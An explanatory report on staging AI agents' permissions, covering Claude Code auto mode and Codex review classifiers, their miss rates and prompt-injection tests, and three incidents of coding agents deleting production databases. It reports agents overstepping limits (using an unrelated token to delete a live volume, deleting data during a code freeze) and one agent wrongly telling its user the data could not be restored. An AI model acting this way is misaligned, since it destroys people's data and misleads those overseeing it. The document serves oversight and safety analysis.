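# Staging what AI agents can act on: tool, money, robot and weapon access behind demonstrated competence

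## What an AI agent can act on and what staged access means

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can explain how to file a travel expense claim, while an agent with access to the right accounts can read the receipts, fill in the form and submit it. Companies and public bodies already use agents to write and run software, spend money, renew prescriptions and drive cars. Agents can also move robots and, in principle, fire weapons.

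Under staged access, the organisation in charge gives an agent narrow permissions at first and widens them in steps, each time only after the agent has shown that it works reliably within its current limits. Many countries license young drivers similarly, with supervised practice, then a test, then a period of restrictions. Each step is a stage, and the evidence the organisation requires before the next stage is a threshold. A move to wider permissions is a promotion, and a move back is a demotion. The organisation may be the laboratory that trained the model, the business that deploys the agent or a government regulator.

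### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, software functions such as a command line, a browser or a payment service, and describes what each tool does and what inputs it takes. According to *How tool use works*, a programming guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own." It writes a structured request, such as the name of a payment tool with an amount and a recipient. The surrounding program reads the request, carries it out and sends the result back to the model as text. The model then writes another request or finishes, and a long task may repeat this loop many times. In a robot, the program passes the request to an actuator, a device such as a motor or a brake that turns a command into movement or force.

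A program receives each request before executing it, so people can set permissions in that program. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which everything runs. Users of the Claude apps choose which tools to switch on and can then set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Outside systems add their own limits. A bank can cap an account, and a database administrator can issue a read-only login.

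Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. The business that deploys the agent usually sees those calls only after they have run, so in practice it can only choose whether to turn the tool on.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent may therefore be allowed to do less than it is able to do. Employers treat people the same way. A junior accountant may have the skill to approve a payment but still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned this into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate each system on two five-point scales, one for what it is technically able to do and one for what the company allows. A risk assessment determines the permitted level, which cannot exceed the capability rating.

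Zheng and colleagues applied the procedure to two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could plan and run repairs unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt the data that other systems use, so a human supervisor approves consequential actions. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, where staff review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Both systems are allowed one level less autonomy than they are capable of, and the company can raise or lower either system's level without reassessing its abilities. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the results to future work, so the paper shows how one company reasons about permissions, but not whether that reasoning prevents harm.

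An agent's competence also doesn't protect a company that grants permissions carelessly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The attack could succeed even if the agent had passed every test of purchasing skill beforehand.

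### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

Reversibility is a recurring criterion in schemes for setting permissions. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology authority, lists it in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the scope of the agent's actions and its autonomy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with irreversible actions such as sending one, executing a trade or deleting a database. An agent can move from a reversible action to an irreversible one with a single click, as when it sends an email it has drafted.

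Three other properties matter as well: the size of the possible harm, the speed of the action and the number of people it affects.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Speed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: changing a program in a repository that keeps old versions | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Small until the change reaches users | Seconds, though testing can come before release | The developers, then every user |
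| Money: a bank transfer to a new recipient | Often not, once the recipient has moved the money | Up to the account's balance or cap | Seconds to days | Usually the account holder |
| Machines: commands to an industrial chemical process | Often not | Injury, death, damage to the plant | Possibly faster than an operator can react | Workers and neighbours |
| Weapons: launching a missile | No | Deaths, possibly a wider war | Minutes | People near the target, or whole populations |

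Circumstances can move an action from one end of the table to the other. A code change that wipes customer records when it runs can't be reversed by restoring the old code. Speed also matters because a person needs time to step in, and some products leave little opportunity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, while two of the five browser agents gave users no way to take part once a task had begun.

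Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls, the data came from a single provider, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests.

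### Stages, action reviews and interlocks

Discussions of agent safety often conflate three safeguards that fail in different ways. The first is the agent's stage, which determines what it can access. At an early stage, an agent in an accounts department might handle only payments to 20 known suppliers. The second is an action review, which checks a single action before it runs. In this case, an employee or a second automated system approves or stops each payment. The third is an interlock, which works independently of the agent and blocks a dangerous action whatever the agent decides. If the bank rejects every transfer above $1,000 from that account, the limit applies even when the agent is confused or hijacked, or the employee is tired.

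A written instruction to the agent never to pay more than $1,000 is not an interlock, because the model may misapply it or an attacker may override it through prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* likewise distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can reach. It says that training and instructions "shape only what the agent tends to do", whereas nobody can steal a password from an environment that never contained it. It also argues that firm outer limits allow looser supervision inside them, and that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

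Interlocks have gaps too. A limit of $1,000 per transfer does not prevent 900 transfers of $999 unless the bank also limits the daily total. In practice a stage usually combines all of these elements, and a promotion may widen the agent's access, drop a review or raise a cap. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with little record of good work face transaction caps and mandatory oversight, that access to sensitive systems end with the task, and that an agent automatically lose its permissions if its reputation suddenly falls. They concede that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This is a problem for any staged scheme, because success at one stage is useful evidence about the next only if the work is similar enough.

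### Five roles for the user

Deployers can also vary how much a person takes part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They take one imaginary agent, keep its model and tools fixed, give it the same research assignment five times, and change only the user's role:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarise an article.
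- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and gives direction while the agent does the work.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

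These levels measure how closely people supervise an agent, which is separate from its reach, or what it can act on. An agent that runs all day unwatched with only a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless, while a low-autonomy agent that keeps stopping for feedback may still have dozens of tools. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, while business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Only four of the 30 agents had safety documentation specific to the agent rather than its underlying model, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25. Unpublished tests may exist, but outsiders have little information about what justified the agents' autonomy.

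Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The outside body would run its own private tests and issue a certificate naming the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate and require a renewal, which could be quick for minor changes.

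The test they sketch only partly suits this purpose. Evaluators would run the agent without help, then add human involvement round by round until it reached a target success rate, and assign the level based on how much help it needed. This measures how much supervision an agent needs to succeed at its tasks, but not how much it should have, which depends on the damage a failure would do.

### The arithmetic behind staging

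A simple formula brings the damage in:

expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a month and makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000, or 10 times a month. If the actions are drafting letters that an employee reads before posting, each mistake might cost $1 of the employee's time, for an expected harm of $10 a month, which most businesses would accept. If the actions are bank transfers and the average mistake loses $5,000, the same failure rate costs $50,000 a month. To reduce that to $10, the failure rate would have to fall to one in five million.

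Staging reduces the other two terms, the number of actions and the loss from each failure. If the agent can make only 200 transfers a month, and a cap holds the loss from any mistake to $50, the expected harm is again $10 at the original failure rate (200 × 0.001 × 50). The business gets some use from the agent and learns how it performs with real money, at a price it can afford. As the evidence improves, the business can raise the volume and the cap. But 200 transfers without a failure would be very weak evidence for a failure rate of one in five million, so later increases are much harder to justify than early ones.

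The formula is a starting point, and in some respects it makes the agent look safer than it is. It gives an average, which is of little use when one failure could bankrupt the firm or kill someone. It also treats the failure rate as a fixed property of the agent, but an attacker who finds one working trick can make a thousand actions fail together.

### Objections

The formula leaves out benefits. If an agent does a job better than the people now doing it, every month it spends at a restricted stage leads to avoidable mistakes. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. Its researchers inferred that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Anthropic sells agents, and the length of a run is a poor measure of its safety.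 Still, permissions may lag behind competence, which is a fair objection to setting thresholds by habit.

People who are asked to approve many actions also tend to stop reading the requests. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. This is an argument against stages that rely on people to review actions, but a weaker one against a stage that relies on narrow access and interlocks.

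A more radical objection is that agents should never be given the last stage of access. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that developers of less autonomous systems control the code the agent can use and can, for example, cut off its communication with third parties. An agent that creates new code can open security holes that no developer foresaw, and may override its guardrails. If so, a good record would not be enough, because it covers only the behaviour that has come up so far. They compared benefits and risks across 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy but many foreseeable harms. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than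 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking between warning systems exposed the error.

The comparison is a qualitative survey of research and product claims, with no measured failure rates, so it cannot show how large the risks are. The argument also depends heavily on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs inside a sealed environment stays within constraints set by someone else. Mitchell and colleagues regard systems under partial human control more favourably, so they could agree with supporters of staging on every stage except the last.

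Other authors leave that stage open. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) calls the rush to full autonomy premature but limits this warning to the present stage of development. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think an observer-only agent might be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that human involvement worsens the results. The six cyber security agencies are stricter about current practice, and in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They conclude, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that organisations should deploy agents "incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks", which amounts to staged access with the upper stages closed for now.

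## Claude Code: from human approval to automated review

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task in a terminal or code editor, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can run a quick test or erase a disk, so an agent with shell access can do most of what its user can do on that computer.

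By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before every file change and shell command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a mode in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Anthropic has since extended this default to its other plans, although organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law still start with human approval.

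The switch lets the agent take many more steps before a person looks at them. Unlike most developers in Staufer and colleagues' review, Anthropic published several sets of safety results for this decision.

### Permission modes

Users choose a mode for each session and can change it at any time. Anthropic documents six:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
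| Manual | Reading files in the project, and commands that only read | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Claude writes a plan, and edits wait until the user approves it |
| Auto | Whatever the rules or the classifier allow | Claude Code blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
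| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few destructive commands still bring up a prompt |

Users can add their own rules to these modes. An allow rule for the project's test command lets the agent run the tests without asking each time, and a deny rule blocks an action even in bypass mode. Rules match the wording of a command, so a rule that requires approval before the agent uploads code can miss an upload command worded differently.

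Users can also add an interlock by running commands in a sandbox, a closed environment where the operating system limits what a command can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users must configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Bypass mode needs no such configuration but gives no protection against hijacking or mistakes. Anthropic advises using it only inside a container or virtual machine without internet access.

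### Habitual approval

Manual approval protects a user only if the user reads the requests. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of them, and the August figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users do push back on some kinds of request. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, though a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, without thinking it dangerous.

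Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Because the agent can write the program itself, such a rule approves almost anything. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These users had expanded the agent's access themselves, with no test of its competence except their own impression of its work.

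That impression seems to grow with use. Anthropic found in its February 2026 research on autonomy that people with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concluded that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

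This is plausible, but interrupting is a weak safeguard against sudden harm. The user has to notice the problem in time, and stopping the agent doesn't bring back a deleted file. None of the five most common reasons for interrupting concerned danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), or because they found Claude slow or excessive (17%).

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Users in *SWE-chat* also corrected the agent after roughly 46% of prompts, so they were evidently paying attention to the results, even if they paid less attention to each command.

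### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, every action goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies decides what happens:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one covering every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
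2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, generally run without review. Developers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. Protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, don't get this shortcut.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier before it runs, including most shell commands, web requests and the launch of any helper agent.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

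The pause in the last step is a small automatic demotion that ends when the user approves the action in the prompt. By default, commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder, skip the classifier. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to answer a prompt about such a command before Claude Code refuses it.

The classifier follows written rules of different strengths, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide. It applies hard denials first, and neither exceptions nor the user's wishes can override them. The built-in hard denial blocks sending private code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Softer denials block actions such as deploying to a live service or force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository. A user can allow these by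 asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not.

Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed commands. It excludes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. A separate scanner checks incoming material and warns the agent about apparent hijacking attempts. The restriction can also withhold useful evidence from the classifier. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job by number, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

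To save time, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions it flags. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, while the full process wrongly stopped 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted.

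In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step back for anyone already reviewing every action carefully.

### Approval modes in OpenAI's Codex

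OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do: only read, write within the project's workspace, or do anything. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the workspace with the network off, and it needs approval to go further. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI had removed a shortcut called "full-auto" and retired an approval policy called "untrusted" by August 2026.

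In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, which has a second Codex agent review requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who approves the requests but leaves the sandbox the same. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer can read tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, so it has more context but also sees more material that could mislead it. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

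*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so only three actions reached a person. Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of agents overstepping.

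OpenAI had the same problem with users' habits. A sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", and someone had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's internal configuration, in which employees cannot turn the sandbox off. Trębacz and colleagues caution that people have misled the reviewer in tests, and that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

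### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's threshold for changing the default in August was that auto mode be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where they approved or rejected Claude Code's requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

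Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the same 110 commands.

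The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 actions an agent submits for review is dangerous. Human reviewers who miss 86.4% of dangerous actions let one through for about every 11,600 actions submitted, while a classifier that misses 11% lets one through for about every 91,000. If the agent submits 1,000 actions a day, a dangerous action gets through on average every 10 days with no review, every 12 days with human review and every 91 days with the classifier. Manual approval therefore requires the user to make a thousand decisions a day and adds less than two days between dangerous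 actions.

The classifier also blocks harmless actions. If it still wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, as in March, it will stop about 364 harmless actions in those 91 days and only about eight dangerous ones. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, so this may be a good tradeoff. But it weakens one piece of Anthropic's supporting evidence, that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, because most denials may well be false alarms when dangerous actions are rare.

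The figure for people may also be too low. The testers had no code, customers or job at risk, and they may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Developers working on their own systems might catch far more. But they would have to catch more than six times as much as the testers did to match 89%, so a more realistic study could easily still find that automated review catches more than people do.

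The classifier's figure may also overstate how well it works. The classifier compares actions with the user's request, so a clearly dangerous command that replaces an ordinary one is probably easier to catch because it has little to do with that request. Claude's real oversteps look more like reasonable attempts to finish the task, and Anthropic's classifier missed a larger share of those in March.

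In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the remaining 11% is still a lot of dangerous commands.

### Real sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

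Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but they are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. The announcement gives no flagging rates. Users also chose their own modes, and those working on fragile live systems may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

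Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

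Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the Claude models were almost as resistant in bypass mode, where 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the result comes far more from the models' own resistance than from the classifier. Trajectory Labs also replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, so the comparison leaves out safeguards that a customer might have.

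Anthropic commissioned this work and reported the results itself. Willison asks for more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that a hijacked agent could use to do harm.

### Independent tests

The first independent evaluation was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and they judged whether each was authorised. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions.

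Part of the gap came from the shortcut that lets file edits inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions, and the agent often edited a file to get the same result when the command it expected was missing. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be hard and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

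Putting the different miss rates into the worked example shows how much depends on the kind of danger:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmful actions let through, if one in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| People, August experiment | 86.4% | 1 in 11,600 |
| People after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 1 in 10,500 |
| Classifier, August experiment | 11% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Classifier, 52 real oversteps in March | 17% | 1 in 59,000 |
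| Classifier, ambiguous requests of Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 1 in 12,300 |

On the ambiguous requests, the classifier performs about as well as the August testers did. Nobody has tested people on the same requests, so they might do better or worse. The rows are also based on very different amounts of data, and 52 cases give only a rough estimate.

Another weakness, identified in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that a reviewer who reads only the command cannot see what it will do. The same command to clean and rebuild a program can delete leftover files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. Across 682 tasks with a hidden or obvious hazard, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval system and 14.8% with auto mode. Across 102 tasks where the harm lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates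 were 71.6% and 62.7%. These tests used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model to run the agent, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

Wu and colleagues built an alternative that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. The system records what changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send. A reviewing model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's classifier with this system, the harm rate fell to 10.0% on the larger set of tasks and 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks. The system wrongly blocked 2.0% of harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

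This works because most effects of a shell command are reversible inside a sealed copy. It would not work for an email or a payment. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, for instance by writing a program that behaves well until it has left the sealed copy.

### Evidence about the reviewer and about the agent

The August experiment measured people and a classifier. Claude did not write the dangerous commands, so the result would have been the same if Claude proposed such commands twice as often. In the worked example, an agent that proposed dangerous actions one-eighth as often would be about as safe with the inattentive testers as the original agent was with the classifier. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often Claude proposes such actions. The Trajectory Labs results cover the agent, but only its resistance to hijacking.

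This matters whenever Anthropic releases a new model. Results from testing the reviewer on a fixed list of commands apply to the new agent only if it makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one. An agent that made fewer crude errors but more plausible-looking ones could get past the reviewer more often, as the ambiguous requests suggest. The reviewer also changes. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

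Better review also encourages people to use the agent more. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes and can leave the agent running for hours. An increase of that size would preserve most of the safety gain in the worked example, but if people ran eight times as many actions, the total number of harmful ones would return to roughly its level under human approval.

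Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice makes sense if a person who sees one important request a day reads it more carefully than someone who sees hundreds. The 1,053-tester study did not examine that situation, but even the testers who had seen the fewest prompts caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

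## Coding agents that deleted production databases

A production database holds the live records a business runs on, such as customers, bookings and payments. Developers usually test changes in a separate copy, called a staging environment, where a mistake affects nobody. In three widely reported incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents destroyed live data. None of the users had asked for a deletion, and two didn't know the agent could make one.

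### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A cloud company called Railway hosted its data. Some reports confuse these companies. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an Amazon cloud key. The two most direct accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by a Railway employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

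On Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway keeps a database's files. This required an API token, a password that programs use to send commands to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that nobody there knew the token could do anything else, and that Railway gave no warning when issuing it. The token covered everything in PocketOS's Railway account, which Abdelwahab confirms was the broadest access available. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation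 step. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

The request that deleted PocketOS's data also made the backups it could see disappear, so the company could not use them to restore the data. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the request also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

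Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, which the agent's request had not destroyed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). PocketOS got all of its data back after about two days of disruption.

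### Credentials as unplanned access

PocketOS had the agent working in staging, a sensible early restriction, but the token made it meaningless. An agent with a command line can use any password or token it can read, so its real permissions include everything those credentials allow. This agent could delete live data because someone had saved a token in a file and Railway allowed its tokens to do that. Nobody at PocketOS had decided to give the agent that power, and a list of its approved tools would not have revealed it.

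The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, went through Railway's process for creating tokens and found that even the narrowest token could perform any operation within one environment. A token for changing production domains could therefore also delete the production database. This makes Abdelwahab's account, that a suitable, narrower type of token existed but Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious, only partly convincing. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, but it apparently couldn't have created one that only managed domains.

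### Replit and the July 2026 case

In the earlier Replit case, the agent didn't have to find a credential. Replit is a platform where an agent builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it in July 2025 when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

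SaaStr says the agent had direct access to production data during development sessions, and that the SaaStr team never imagined that the preview and development versions shared one database. Replit had built this access into its product, so SaaStr never decided whether to grant it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

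In the third case, the developer deliberately connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to July 28, 2026. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, adds that the agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The developer was trying Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and lost the data within ten minutes. The agent had not gone through any earlier stage where it could show that it handled databases safely.

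The agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of a database. Prisma works out what a database should look like by replaying the project's past changes in a disposable "shadow" database. It wipes this shadow database at the start of every run without asking, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog. The agent ran a command that compares two database structures, but entered the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding its tables from an outdated list of changes.

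The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated list didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Most of the content was restored from backups and other sources. Even a careful action review could have missed this command, because it looked like a harmless comparison to anyone who didn't recognise the address.

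### Four ways to prevent or limit the loss

The same four measures come up in most discussions of these incidents, but they would not have worked equally well in each:

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Replit, July 2025 | Personal website, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission the agent held | Full access to the hosting account | Write access to the live database | Write access to the live database |
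| Who decided to grant it | Nobody | Replit, without the user realising | The developer |
| Would a narrower credential have stopped the loss? | Yes, if it allowed only domain changes | Yes, if it was read-only | Yes, if it was read-only |
| Would separate test and live systems? | Only if no credential within reach worked on the live one | Yes | Yes |
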